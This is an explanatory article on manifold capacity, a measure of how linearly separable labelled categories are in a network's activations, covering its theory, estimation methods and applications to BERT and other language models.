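# Manifold capacity in language models: measuring how separable categories are inside a transformer

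## Categories as clouds of activations in a transformer

Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear classifier can tell categories apart in a neural network's activations. It is roughly the number of categories a layer can keep separable per dimension of its activations. The categories can be anything with a label, such as words, parts of speech, or the possible answers to a classification task in a prompt. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) used statistical physics to develop the theory for populations of neurons that respond to objects, and researchers have since applied it to artificial networks for images, speech and text.

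### From a sentence to a point

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The transformer, the design behind BERT, Llama and most other current language models, starts by looking up a fixed vector for each token, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it reads. Each computes an update and adds it to a running total, and this running total, kept at every token position, is the residual stream. (BERT rescales the total after every addition. Llama 3.1 rescales only the copy that the next part reads.)

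Recording the stream after a given layer gives one activation vector per token. The base version of BERT, which Google released in 2018, has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so each token in a sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and each layer moves that point. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), the first study to apply manifold capacity to transformers, uses one point per word, averaging the vectors when a word has several tokens.

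The word "back" is a noun in "my back hurts", an adjective in "the back door", an adverb in "she looked back" and a particle in "he paid back the loan". The 2020 study includes it, with these four tags, in a list of 25 ambiguous words from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which annotators marked the part of speech of every word. If a researcher collects fifty sentences for each use, runs them through BERT and records the vector at "back" after the sixth layer, the result is 200 points in four clouds of fifty. Each cloud is what this literature calls a manifold.

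The four clouds begin in nearly the same place because all 200 points start from the same embedding and differ only in a second vector, which encodes the position in the sentence. Two occurrences at the same position coincide exactly, even if one is a noun and the other an adverb, so no classifier can separate them. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* reports such collisions for 0.032 per cent of word pairs in the embedding layer and for none in the layers above. Any later separation between the noun and the adverb must come from the surrounding words, through attention.

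BERT can attend to tokens on both sides of a word, but models that generate text from left to right, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, cannot attend to later tokens. When a left-to-right model processes "back" in "the back door", it has no access to "door", and the sentence could also continue as "the back of the house", where "back" is a noun. The adjective and noun clouds may therefore overlap at that position, however good the model is.

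The researcher chooses the labels, so the same vector can belong to several manifolds. Grouping by word puts every occurrence of "back" in one cloud, while grouping by part of speech puts the "back" in "my back hurts" in a noun cloud with "market" and "company". For its main measurements, the 2020 study used 80 frequent words and, separately, 33 part-of-speech tags, with 50 randomly chosen occurrences of each.

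In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the surface of a sphere does. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, warn that the structures neuroscientists call manifolds often fail this definition, because neural responses are noisy and experiments sample them sparsely. In vision, the samples at least come from a smooth surface. If a face turns slowly, the response moves along a curve. Text has no equivalent of this gradual turn, because no series of intermediate sentences leads from "my back hurts" to "my back aches". The term "manifold" here therefore means only a labelled cloud of points.

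### Straight cuts through the clouds

A linear readout multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" or "no" depending on the sign of the sum. If a layer had only two activations, every point would lie on a plane, and the points where the sum is zero would form a straight line separating "yes" from "no". Adding a constant to the sum lets the line lie anywhere on the plane. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary called a hyperplane separates the two outputs.

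Suppose the four uses of "back" are four small clouds at the corners of a square, with noun at the top left, adjective at the top right, adverb at the bottom right and particle at the bottom left. A dichotomy assigns +1 or −1 to each cloud, and all fifty points in a cloud take the same sign, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 dichotomies. A horizontal line separates noun and adjective from adverb and particle, a vertical line separates noun and particle from adjective and adverb, and a line across a corner separates any single cloud from the other three. Counting both choices of sign, and the two trivial cases in which all four clouds have the same sign, a straight line can realise 14 of the 16. The other two give noun and adverb one sign and adjective and particle the other, and no straight line can separate those pairs.

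A third dimension removes the failure, because raising the noun and adverb clouds off the sheet makes room for a flat plane between them and the other two. The size of the clouds also matters. If each one grows until it overlaps its neighbours, the horizontal and vertical cuts fail too, even though the centres have not moved. Manifold capacity quantifies this trade-off between the number of clouds, their shape and the number of available dimensions. It uses random dichotomies because it measures how separable the whole arrangement is, whichever grouping a later task may need.

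A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on a model's frozen activations to predict a label chosen in advance, such as whether a word is a noun, and then scores on held-out examples. Probes were the standard tool for such questions before capacity analysis reached language models, and they are still widely used. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* argues that a probe's accuracy does not explain the geometry behind it, and that high accuracy need not mean that the model encodes the linguistic structure in question.

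### Untangling

The expectation that categories become easier to separate from layer to layer comes from research on vision. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, started from the fact that an object almost never casts the same image on the retina twice. About a million retinal ganglion cells carry each glimpse to the brain, so each glimpse is a point in a space of about a million dimensions. All the images that one face can produce as it turns, moves and changes size form a curved surface in that space, called the face's object manifold.

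Two faces produce two such surfaces. A hyperplane can separate them in a good representation, but in the retina they are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The surfaces never touch, so the retina's response contains all the information needed to tell the faces apart, even though no hyperplane can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox illustrated this with computer models of two faces rendered at 120 × 120 pixels. Mild changes of pose, position, size and lighting were enough to tangle the surfaces.

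They proposed that the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition in primates, untangles these surfaces stage by stage. Linear classifiers working on firing rates in the inferior temporal cortex, at the far end of the stream, could decide an object's category within 300 milliseconds of the image's appearance. The test is linear because a single neuron can carry it out by summing weighted inputs and firing above a threshold. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, add that the later stages cannot create information about the object and can only put it into a form that a weighted sum can use. A category can therefore be fully present in an early layer and still score badly on a linear test.

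The proposal also shifted the focus of measurement from single neurons to populations. Neurophysiologists had long studied tuning, the way a single neuron's response varies with the stimulus, and had found neurons in the inferior temporal cortex that respond to faces or complex shapes even when size and position change somewhat. DiCarlo and Cox argued that no single neuron needs this tolerance as long as the population keeps objects apart. Many neurons show what Chung and Abbott describe as mixed selectivity, meaning that their responses depend on several variables at once, so simple analyses of tuning fail.

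Analyzing units one at a time can miss how well they separate categories together. Suppose two units in a transformer layer both range from 0 to 10 over the sentences with "back". The first unit's value is always slightly higher than the second's for nouns and slightly lower for adjectives. Neither unit alone separates the categories, because each takes high and low values for both. The difference between the two units, which is a weighted sum, separates them perfectly. DiCarlo and colleagues compare the population view to studying aerodynamics, rather than feathers, to understand flight.

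Earlier population measures were of two kinds, with little to connect them. Measures of shape, such as curvature or dimensionality, had no clear relation to how well a classifier would perform, and classifier scores did not explain why performance rose or fell. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, used capacity to connect the two, since the theory derives separability from the clouds' size, dimension and correlations with one another.

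### What image and speech networks showed

Cohen and colleagues tested the untangling idea on networks trained to name the object in a photograph. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, they drew fifty object classes at a time and tracked the clouds from the pixels to the last feature layer. Capacity rose from barely above the baseline for random groups of images at the pixels to about ten times that baseline in the last layers. In the clouds built from the highest-scoring tenth of each class's images, the effective dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20, and the radius, a measure of relative size, fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. VGG-16, a deeper network, showed a similar pattern and reached a higher capacity.

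Two controls link the effect to learning. Capacity improved very little in an untrained AlexNet with random weights, so the architecture alone does not make the classes much easier to separate. When Cohen and colleagues shuffled the images among the classes, capacity did not rise in the trained network, so later layers do not make arbitrary groupings of points easier to separate.

*Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (Stephenson, Feather and colleagues, 2020) studied a convolutional network trained to recognise words. Word manifolds, each made up of one word as spoken by fifty different people, became more separable towards the output, as expected given that the training labels were words. The paper also studied Deep Speech 2, which had learned only to transcribe 960 hours of speech into letters. Word manifolds became more separable there too, though less strongly, and so to some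 degree did those for phonemes and parts of speech. This second result is more relevant to language models, because their training does not supply category labels either.

The part-of-speech result could partly reflect how well the network separates individual words. Many words have only one part of speech, so a network that separates words also largely separates nouns from determiners. Testing ambiguous words such as "back" removes this effect, because the same word appears in every cloud.

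Stephenson and colleagues also sorted recordings by who was speaking. In both systems the speaker manifolds became more tangled with depth, and in the word-recognition network they ended up less separable than in the same network before training. When trained to recognize speakers instead, the convolutional network untangled the speaker manifolds but not the word manifolds. Capacity therefore rises only for the categories that serve the task, and other properties of the input can become harder to separate linearly in the same layers.

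### What a language model has to keep

A classifier of images or spoken words outputs only a label, and its training does not reward it for keeping details such as the angle of the photograph or the voice of the speaker, so it can discard them. A language model cannot discard its input as freely. The vector at "back" has to take in enough context to mark the word as a noun or a particle, but it also has to preserve the word itself, because other positions use that information through attention. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* describes this as a competition between gaining information from the neighbouring words and losing information about the original one.

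The training task also affects how separable words are at each layer. A left-to-right model has to turn the vector at each position into a prediction of the next token. At "back" in "he paid back the loan", the last layer should favour "the", and the identity of the current word matters only as far as it helps that prediction. BERT instead learns to use the rest of the sentence to recover words that have been replaced by a placeholder token. The starting vector at a replaced position contains no information about the missing word, so all the separation between words has to develop through the layers. Words at visible positions are well separated from the start, and mixing in context can only reduce that separation.

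Work on vision models suggests that capacity rises with depth. In a transformer, the direction of change depends on whether the label names the input word or the word the model has to produce. In BERT, capacity for word identity rises through the layers when a placeholder hides the word and falls when the word is visible.

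## Manifold capacity: definition and calculation

Manifold capacity extends an older result about single points to clouds of vectors. If each category is a single vector, a dichotomy assigns each point its own sign, and counting alone gives the number of dichotomies a linear readout can realise. Clouds require more theory, but any formula for them has to agree with the count for points when each cloud shrinks to a single point.

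### Counting dichotomies for points

P points have 2^P dichotomies. Thomas Cover, in *Geometrical and statistical properties of systems of linear inequalities with applications in pattern recognition* (1965), counted how many of them a hyperplane through the origin can realise in N dimensions:

C(P, N) = 2 × the sum of (P − 1 choose k) for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

The positions of the points make no difference as long as the points are in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. In two dimensions, this means that no two points lie on the same line through the origin.

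For four points in two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 dichotomies. We can check this by rotating the weight vector through a full circle. A point changes sign each time the weight vector crosses the perpendicular to it, which happens twice per turn. Four points therefore produce eight sign changes, which divide the circle into eight arcs, and each arc gives one dichotomy.

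A line could separate 14 of the 16 labelings of the four clouds at the corners of a square because it could lie anywhere on the plane. Adding a constant to the weighted sum has the same effect as giving every point a third coordinate equal to 1 and making the boundary pass through the origin. With N = 3, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

Dividing the count by 2^P gives the probability that a random dichotomy is separable, which equals the probability of at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 when P is at most N, and exactly one half at P = 2N. In high dimensions, the probability drops steeply around P = 2N. In the 768 dimensions of BERT, 1,400 randomly labelled points in general position are separable more than 99.9 per cent of the time, 1,536 points half the time, and 1,700 points less than once in 10,000 attempts. The capacity for points is therefore 2 per dimension.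 In low dimensions, the drop is more gradual. Ten points are separable in 25 per cent of cases in four dimensions, 50 per cent in five and 75 per cent in six.

### Gardner's capacity and the margin

Cover's count includes dichotomies that a hyperplane can only just realise. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner, in *The space of interactions in neural network models* (1988), found a way to require some clearance. She calculated the volume of all the weight vectors that realise a random dichotomy with a margin κ, the minimum distance between the hyperplane and the nearest point. As Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, explains, this volume is exponentially large in N below the capacity and zero above it. The point at which it vanishes gives the capacity:

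1/α(κ) = ∫ (κ − t)² φ(t) dt, for t from −∞ to κ

Here φ is the standard normal density, and t is roughly the weighted sum that a readout fitted to all the other points would give a point, counted as positive if the point falls on its correct side. If t is at least κ, the point needs no correction. Otherwise the readout has to shift by κ − t. In N dimensions, the squared shifts can add up to at most N, so capacity is reached when P times the average squared shift per point equals N.

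With no margin, half the points need a correction, the squared correction averages 1/2 over all points, and the capacity is 2, matching Cover's count. With a margin of κ = 1, measured in standard deviations of a random weighted sum, the average rises to 1.92 and the capacity falls to 0.52. For large margins, the capacity approaches 1/κ². Studies of language models set the margin to zero or close to it. For example, *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* used 10⁻⁸.

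### From points to manifolds

When the points are replaced by clouds, P is the number of manifolds, and manifold capacity is the ratio of manifolds to dimensions, α = P/N, at which about half of the dichotomies are separable. An experimenter with a fixed set of categories cannot easily add more, but can reduce the number of dimensions until only half of the dichotomies remain separable. The number of dimensions at that point is the critical dimension N*, and the capacity is α = P/N*. If 33 part-of-speech tags have a critical dimension of 330, their capacity is 0.1.

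Chung and colleagues showed that capacity is bounded by two extreme cases. If every manifold shrinks to a point, the capacity is 2. If each manifold instead extends without limit in D directions, the weight vector must be at right angles to all of them, since otherwise part of the manifold would cross the boundary. P manifolds then use up PD dimensions, leaving N − PD for separating P points, which gives a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D). With D = 10, the capacity is 0.095, about a twentieth of the value for points.

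Between these limits, the size and shape of the clouds determine the capacity. Only their convex hulls matter, since a hyperplane with all the sampled points on one side also has everything between them on that side. The formula that Chung and colleagues derived is an average of a constrained minimum distance:

1/α = the average over T of min ‖V − T‖², where V must satisfy V · S ≥ κ for every point S of the manifold

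The formula describes one manifold in its own coordinates, with D axes for its variation and one for its offset from the origin. T is a vector of D + 1 independent standard normal numbers. It represents what a readout fitted to all the other manifolds would produce along these axes, and V is the result after a correction for this manifold. If T already puts the whole manifold on the correct side, V equals T. Otherwise, V is the nearest vector to T that does so. The penalty is the squared distance between T and V. The correction points in the direction of a point in the manifold's convex hull, called the anchor point, and the manifold's radius and dimension come from how this point moves as T varies.

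The formula can be solved by hand in two cases. When the manifold is a single point, only the offset axis remains, and the formula becomes Gardner's. When the manifold fills all D directions, V must be zero along each of them. Each direction then contributes 1 on average and the offset contributes 1/2, for a total of D + 1/2. Its reciprocal matches the limit of 2/(1 + 2D).

When the manifolds have different shapes, 1/α is the average of the reciprocals of their individual capacities. This makes α a harmonic mean, so the least separable categories affect it most. If half of the categories have a capacity of 0.4 and the other half 0.04, α is 0.073 rather than the arithmetic mean of 0.22.

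### The replica argument and its assumptions

The formula comes from the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets. In outline, it works as follows.

1. Write down the volume Z of all weight vectors of a fixed length that put every manifold on its correct side with margin κ.
2. Average the logarithm of Z over random manifolds and random signs. A few unusually easy arrangements would dominate the average of Z itself, while the logarithm reflects the typical case.
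3. Because this average is hard to calculate directly, calculate the average of Zⁿ instead. This is the joint volume for n copies, or replicas, of the readout that all face the same manifolds. Then extend the result from whole numbers n down to n = 0, where it yields the average logarithm.
4. Once the random orientations have averaged out, the result depends only on how similar the copies are to one another. Assume that every pair is equally similar. In very high dimensions a single value of this similarity dominates.
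5. Increase the number of manifolds. The volume shrinks and the copies grow more alike, until at some load they coincide. That load is the capacity.

The extension to n = 0 is not generally rigorous, so its results need independent checks. For points without a margin, the method reproduces the capacity of 2 that Cover obtained by exact counting. For manifolds, Chung and colleagues compared the theory with simulations that searched directly for the best separating hyperplane.

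The derivation also assumes that the numbers of manifolds and dimensions go to infinity at a fixed ratio while D stays fixed. It further assumes that the manifolds' centres and axes point in independent random directions, that each manifold is equally likely to have either sign, and that the hyperplane passes through the origin.

The centres of the categories in a language model are not independent. The 80 words in the 2020 study include "year" and "years", "share" and "shares", and "said" and "says", and the clouds for such pairs probably lie in related directions. Two nearby clouds are easy to classify when they have the same sign and hard when their signs differ. The formula for a single manifold among random others does not capture this effect.

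Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung extended the theory to correlated manifolds in *Linear classification of neural manifolds with correlated variability* (2023). A later version, set out in Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, works with the measured positions of all the manifolds at once:

1/α = (1/P) × the average over y and t of ‖proj(t)‖²

In this formula, y is a random dichotomy, t is a standard normal vector in all N dimensions, and proj(t) is the point closest to t in a cone that the manifolds span together. The formula no longer assumes random centres, because any correlation between the manifolds changes the shape of the cone. According to Chou and colleagues, the difference between the result and a direct simulation shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

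### Measuring capacity by random projection

The direct simulation follows the definition of N* by projecting all the activations onto n random directions, drawing random dichotomies and recording how many are separable. The separable fraction rises from almost none at small n to nearly all at large n. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical dimension as the smallest n at which the manifolds stay separable with probability at least one half. The paper contrasts N*, which reflects an average over many random subspaces, with a support vector machine, which looks for the best hyperplane in the full space.

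A bisection search finds N* without trying every n. It tests a value in the middle of the range, keeps the half that must contain the crossing, and repeats. In the 2020 study, each test used 51 random dichotomies and 20 samples per category, and the search stopped when the separable fraction came within 0.05 of one half or after 100 rounds. With 51 dichotomies, chance alone moves the measured fraction by about 0.07, so a single search locates N* only approximately. The study left the embedding layer out of the search because of the coinciding points there.

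The simulation also cannot return a capacity below P/N, because the categories must already be separable in the full space. For 80 words in 768 dimensions, the smallest measurable capacity is 0.104.

Chou and colleagues (2025) define simulated capacity using a sum over all n instead of a halfway point. The printed definition divides P by the sum of the separable fractions, which would give a lower capacity to manifolds that are easier to separate. The sum has to be over the inseparable fractions to match their explanation.

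### Measuring capacity with a cone

The second method avoids the search. It takes a dichotomy and reverses every activation vector whose label is −1, so that a readout separates the categories exactly when it gives a positive sum for all of the resulting signed points. All combinations of the signed points with non-negative weights form a cone with its tip at the origin. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the formula

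N* = E‖proj(t)‖²

where t is again a standard normal vector and proj(t) is the nearest point of the cone. Each t requires the solution of a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, and the average over many draws of t gives N*. In contrast to a trained probe, the calculation has no regularisation to tune and no split into training and test data.

The average squared length measures how many dimensions the cone effectively fills. It equals k if the cone is a complete subspace of k dimensions, and is smaller if the cone is narrower. Randomly projecting onto n directions discards the other N − n. If some combination of the signed points lies in the discarded directions, the projection sends it to zero, and no readout can give a positive sum for every point in it. Such a combination is more likely when the cone is wider. As n increases, separation goes from unlikely to likely near n =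 N*.

A few small cases show how the formula behaves.

- **All signed points in one direction.** The cone is a single ray. Half of the time t points away from it and the projection is zero, and otherwise the projection has an average squared length of 1. N* is therefore 1/2, the lowest possible value.
- **Two signed points at right angles.** The cone is a quarter of a plane. The projection keeps each of the two coordinates of t when it is positive and sets it to zero when it is negative. Each coordinate contributes 1/2, so N* = 1.
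- **256 signed points, all at right angles to one another.** Each again contributes 1/2, and N* = 128.

For two signed points separated by an angle of θ degrees, the average is 1/2 + θ/180, which is 0.83 at 60 degrees and 1.17 at 120 degrees.

### The value for unstructured data

Capacity stays above zero even when the labels are unrelated to the activations. Suppose each of P categories contains m points in independent random directions. Cover's count for these Pm points gives a boundary at Pm = 2N, so P/N = 2/m. The cone gives the same answer, since each point adds about 1/2 to N*. This baseline is 0.04 with 50 samples per category and 0.1 with 20.

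*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* tested this by shuffling the labels while keeping the size of each group. The capacity of the shuffled groups closely matched 2/m for all five kinds of linguistic label. When the groups differ in size, m is the average size. The corpus had only 12, 12, 5 and 4 words at the four greatest depths of the sentence tree, compared with 50 at each of the other 18 depths, so the baseline for dependency depth is 0.047 instead of 0.04.

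The study describes 2/m as a lower bound, but the capacity of a real cloud can fall below it. For fifty points, 2/m is 0.04, but the points can extend in 49 directions, and the limit of 2/(1 + 2D) for very large manifolds is then about 0.02. Capacity falls below 2/m when the points of a category are spread widely around a centre close to the origin, so that they oppose one another, which random points do not do systematically.

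Raw values are therefore hard to interpret without the sample size. In the same study, further training of BERT on part-of-speech tagging raised the capacity for the 33 tags from 0.0903 after one step to 0.2361 after fifty. These values are 2.3 and 5.9 times the unstructured baseline of 0.04, and they correspond to critical dimensions of about 365 and 140. With 20 samples per tag, the unstructured baseline would have been above 0.09. Adding samples can enlarge a cloud but not shrink it, so capacity stays the same or falls as m grows, even though the model has not changed.

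### Three labelling schemes

The three studies of language models all report a quantity called manifold capacity, but they average over different dichotomies.

The 2020 study gives each category an independent random sign, as the original theory does. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, separate one category at a time from the rest. Their main data are sentences that each carry one of five sentiments, which allows five such dichotomies. They take N* from the point where the curve of separable fractions is steepest. Chun and colleagues use a single dichotomy. They collect activations from 256 logic problems and label each by whether a particular intermediate result is true or false. They then calculate 2/N*, because they count the two truth values as P = 2.

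| Study | Categories | Samples | Dichotomies | Value for unstructured points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergence of Separable Manifolds* | 80 words or 33 part-of-speech tags | 50 per category | a random sign for each category | 0.04 |
| Kirsanov and colleagues | 5 sentiments | 100 per category | one category against the other four | 0.02 |
| Chun and colleagues | 2 truth values | 256 in total | true against false | 0.016 |

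The way signs are assigned affects the capacity even when the activations are identical. Suppose two categories have each collapsed to a single point, with an angle of 150 degrees between them. If they have opposite signs, reversing one of them leaves an angle of 30 degrees, so N* is 0.67 and the capacity is 3. If they have the same sign, the angle stays at 150 degrees and N* is 1.33. A scheme with random signs averages the two cases, which gives N* = 1 and a capacity of 2. The capacity would be 2 at any other angle too, in line with Cover's finding that the positions of single points do not affect it. With opposite signs only, the capacity ranges from 1.33 to 4 depending on the angle.

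With more categories, the one-against-the-rest and random schemes differ in which dichotomies they count. Five categories have 32 dichotomies. Two give every category the same sign, 10 set one category against four, and 20 set two against three. Kirsanov and colleagues leave out the last 20. Suppose the five categories form tight clusters at the corners of a regular pentagon. A straight line can cut off any one corner or any two neighbouring corners, but not two corners that aren't neighbours. In two dimensions, this arrangement would score 100 per cent under the one-against-the-rest scheme but 69 per cent under the random scheme, because only 22 of the 32 dichotomies are separable.

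Unequal group sizes can themselves affect capacity. Chung and colleagues report that when only a small fraction f of random points have the rarer label, capacity grows in proportion to 1/(f |log f|), provided that the readout has an adjustable threshold. A readout through the origin has no explicit threshold, but if all the activations share a constant component, that component can serve as one.

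Capacities from these different studies therefore cannot be compared with each other, regardless of which models were examined. Dividing by the unstructured baseline removes the effect of sample size but not that of the labelling. Within a study, capacities can be compared across layers, prompts or points in a text, provided that the number of samples and the labelling stay the same.

### Few categories and the many-manifold limit

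The original theory describes infinitely many manifolds in infinitely many dimensions. Eighty words in 768 dimensions come reasonably close, and the 2020 study found that theoretical and simulated values matched well. Five sentiments are much further from that limit. If each sentiment were a single point, 31 per cent of random dichotomies would be separable in two dimensions and 69 per cent in three, so no whole number of dimensions would make exactly half of them separable. Kirsanov and colleagues note that with finite data the transition is smooth and N* is approximate. Clouds of 100 sentences need more dimensions than single points do, which makes the transition sharper relative to N*, but five dichotomies are still few to average over.

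With two categories and one labelling, there is no average over dichotomies to take. The cone formula still works, because N* describes the actual set of 256 signed points and does not depend on a large P. But the capacity α = 2/N* is now an index of how easily one particular distinction can be read out, not a number of categories per dimension. For example, if all the true cases collapsed to one point and all the false cases to the opposite point, N* would be 1/2 and the capacity 4, twice what Cover's count allows for randomly labelled points, but the layer could not hold four separable categories for each of its dimensions.

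## Manifold radius, dimension and correlation

Two layers can have the same capacity for different reasons. The categories in one may form small clouds of points that vary in many directions, while those in the other form larger clouds that vary in only a few. To tell such cases apart, Chung and colleagues broke capacity down into a radius and a dimension. Both depend only on the points that limit where a separating plane can lie.

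### Anchor points

A support vector machine builds its separating plane from a few points near the boundary and ignores the rest. For manifolds, one point from each is enough. The weight vector with the largest margin has the form

w = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λ_P y_P x_P, with every λ at least 0

where y is the sign of a manifold, x is its anchor point, and λ measures how strongly the manifold constrains the plane. If every cloud shrank to its anchor point, the best readout would stay the same.

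A cloud's anchor point depends on all the other clouds and on the signs. In one dichotomy, the noun uses of "back" may have to be separated from the adverbs, and the anchor point then lies on the edge of the noun cloud that faces the adverbs. A different dichotomy moves it to another edge. The theory represents this variation with the random vector T from the capacity formula, so each cloud has a distribution of anchor points.

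An anchor point also doesn't have to be a recorded activation. The convex hull of fifty samples has flat faces and straight edges, and if the plane rests against an edge, the anchor point lies somewhere between the two samples at its ends. If a cloud is so large that the plane has to contain all of it, the anchor point lies in the cloud's interior. A cloud far enough from the plane has λ = 0 and doesn't influence the readout, in which case Chung and colleagues use the cloud's closest point to the plane as its anchor point.

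### Radius and dimension

In the theory, all lengths are in units of the distance from the origin to the cloud's centre. This centre is an average of the points where planes approaching from random directions first touch the cloud. It can differ from the mean of the samples because a dense core of samples inside the cloud doesn't affect it.

Let s be the offset of the anchor point from the centre, and let t be the part of T that lies along the D directions in which the cloud varies. The manifold radius R and the manifold dimension D_M are then

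R² = the average of ‖s‖²

D_M = the average of (t · s/‖s‖)²

The radius is a ratio of noise to signal. It falls if the cloud shrinks, or if the cloud stays the same size and its centre moves away from the origin.

The dimension measures how closely the anchor point can line up with t. The component of t along any fixed direction is a standard normal number, whose square averages 1. If the cloud is a line segment, the anchor point can only move along that line, so D_M is 1. In a sphere with D dimensions, the anchor point always lies opposite t, so the formula gives the full squared length of t, which averages D.

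For most other shapes, the dimension depends on the size of the cloud. Chung and colleagues computed it for an ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. When the ellipsoid is small, the short axes hardly matter and D_M is about 14. As it grows without changing shape, even the short axes become long compared with the distance to the origin, and D_M rises towards 200. A reported drop in manifold dimension can therefore mean that the clouds became flatter, or only that they shrank relative to their distance from the origin.

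### Spheres as the reference case

Spheres are the simplest clouds with both a radius and a dimension, and their capacity has an exact formula. With no margin, 1/α is the average penalty over random draws of t and of t₀, the component of T along the centre. There are three cases:

- If t₀ is at least R‖t‖, the whole sphere is already on the correct side and the penalty is 0.
- If t₀ lies between −‖t‖/R and R‖t‖, the plane touches the sphere at one point and the penalty is (R‖t‖ − t₀)²/(1 + R²).
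- If t₀ is below −‖t‖/R, the readout has to become constant across the whole sphere, and the penalty is ‖t‖² + t₀².

When D is large, the length of t is always close to √D, which leads to a simpler expression. Moving from the centre of the sphere to its worst point lowers the weighted sum by about R√D. Separating spheres is therefore much like separating their centres with a margin of R√D. After a correction for the length of the anchor points, the result is

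α ≈ α₀(R√D/√(1 + R²))

where α₀ is Gardner's capacity for points at a given margin. Chung and colleagues found that the same expression works for clouds of other shapes, provided that R and D are their manifold radius and dimension. In practice a dimension of about 5 is enough.

For small R, the square root in the denominator is close to 1, so capacity depends almost entirely on the product R√D. Spheres with R = 0.1 and D = 100 have a capacity of 0.52, and those with R = 0.2 and D = 25 have 0.53. Halving the radius compensates for a fourfold increase in dimension. Capacity stays high only while R√D is around 1 or less, so clouds that vary in 100 directions need a radius of at most about a tenth of their distance from the origin.

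When R√D is well above 1, α₀ is roughly one over the squared margin, and the expression becomes

α ≈ (1 + R⁻²)/D

This is the version that researchers usually quote. For very large clouds, it approaches 1/D, close to the exact limit of 2/(1 + 2D).

### A worked example

With D = 10 and R = 1, the short formula gives a capacity of (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. Halving the dimension doubles the capacity to 0.4. Halving the radius instead raises it to (1 + 4)/10 = 0.5, so in this case halving the radius appears to help more than halving the dimension.

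The exact values for spheres show how accurate this is. When R = 1, the exact formula reduces to 2/(D + 1), which is 0.18 for ten dimensions and 0.33 for five.

| Dimension | Radius | (1 + R⁻²)/D | Margin expression | Exact value for a sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 1.24 | 1.26 |

The short formula ranks the first three cases correctly but exaggerates the differences. Halving the radius still raises capacity slightly more than halving the dimension, but the exact capacities are 0.36 and 0.33 instead of 0.5 and 0.4. The error comes from a term of about 1/(1 + R²) that the short formula leaves out of 1/α. This term is never more than 1, so it matters little when 1/α is 50 and a lot when 1/α is 2. At capacities between 0.1 and 0.2, with a radius of 1 or less, it is 5 to 20 per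 cent of 1/α.

In the last row, the short formula gives a capacity of 10.1, although the capacity of randomly labelled manifolds cannot exceed 2. The formula fails because R√D is only 0.32, and it is valid only when R√D is well above 1.

For very large clouds, by contrast, the formula remains accurate but the radius has little effect on capacity. Halving R from 10 to 5 raises the capacity by only 3 per cent, whereas halving the dimension still doubles it. The effect of a change in radius therefore depends on the starting radius, so a plot of radius across layers does not show how much each change contributed to capacity.

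### Correlated manifolds and the GLUE measures

Chung and colleagues named two ways in which real data break the assumption of independent random directions, and they push capacity in opposite directions.

Correlation between manifold centres usually lowers capacity. Centre correlation is the average absolute correlation between the centre vectors of different manifolds. Two centres at distance 1 from the origin are 1.41 apart if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.45 apart if their correlation is 0.9. A readout that has to give them different signs can use only this smaller gap. Each cloud's radius is unchanged, but it is now about three times as large relative to the gap.

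Correlation between the clouds' directions of variation raises capacity. A readout's output must not depend on the variation within each cloud, and meeting this requirement takes fewer dimensions if all clouds vary in the same directions. Suppose that clouds in a 768-dimensional layer extend without limit in 10 directions. If every cloud has its own 10 directions, the layer can separate about 73 clouds. If all clouds share the same 10 directions, only those 10 dimensions are lost, and the remaining 758 can separate 1,516 clouds.

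Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced GLUE, a framework that includes these correlations, in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*. GLUE finds the anchor points of all clouds together, from their actual positions, and splits each anchor point into a centre, which is the average position of its cloud's anchor points, and an axis part, which is the offset from that centre. Chou and colleagues explain how the measures follow from this split in their 2025 study of feature learning.

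The capacity formula for correlated manifolds projects a random vector t onto the cone of signed points. If a is the squared length of this projection, 1/α is the average of a divided by the number of manifolds, P. Subtracting the centres and projecting t onto the cone of the axis parts alone gives a second squared length, b. The effective measures are then

effective dimension D = the average of b, divided by P

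effective radius R = the square root of the average of a/(b − a)

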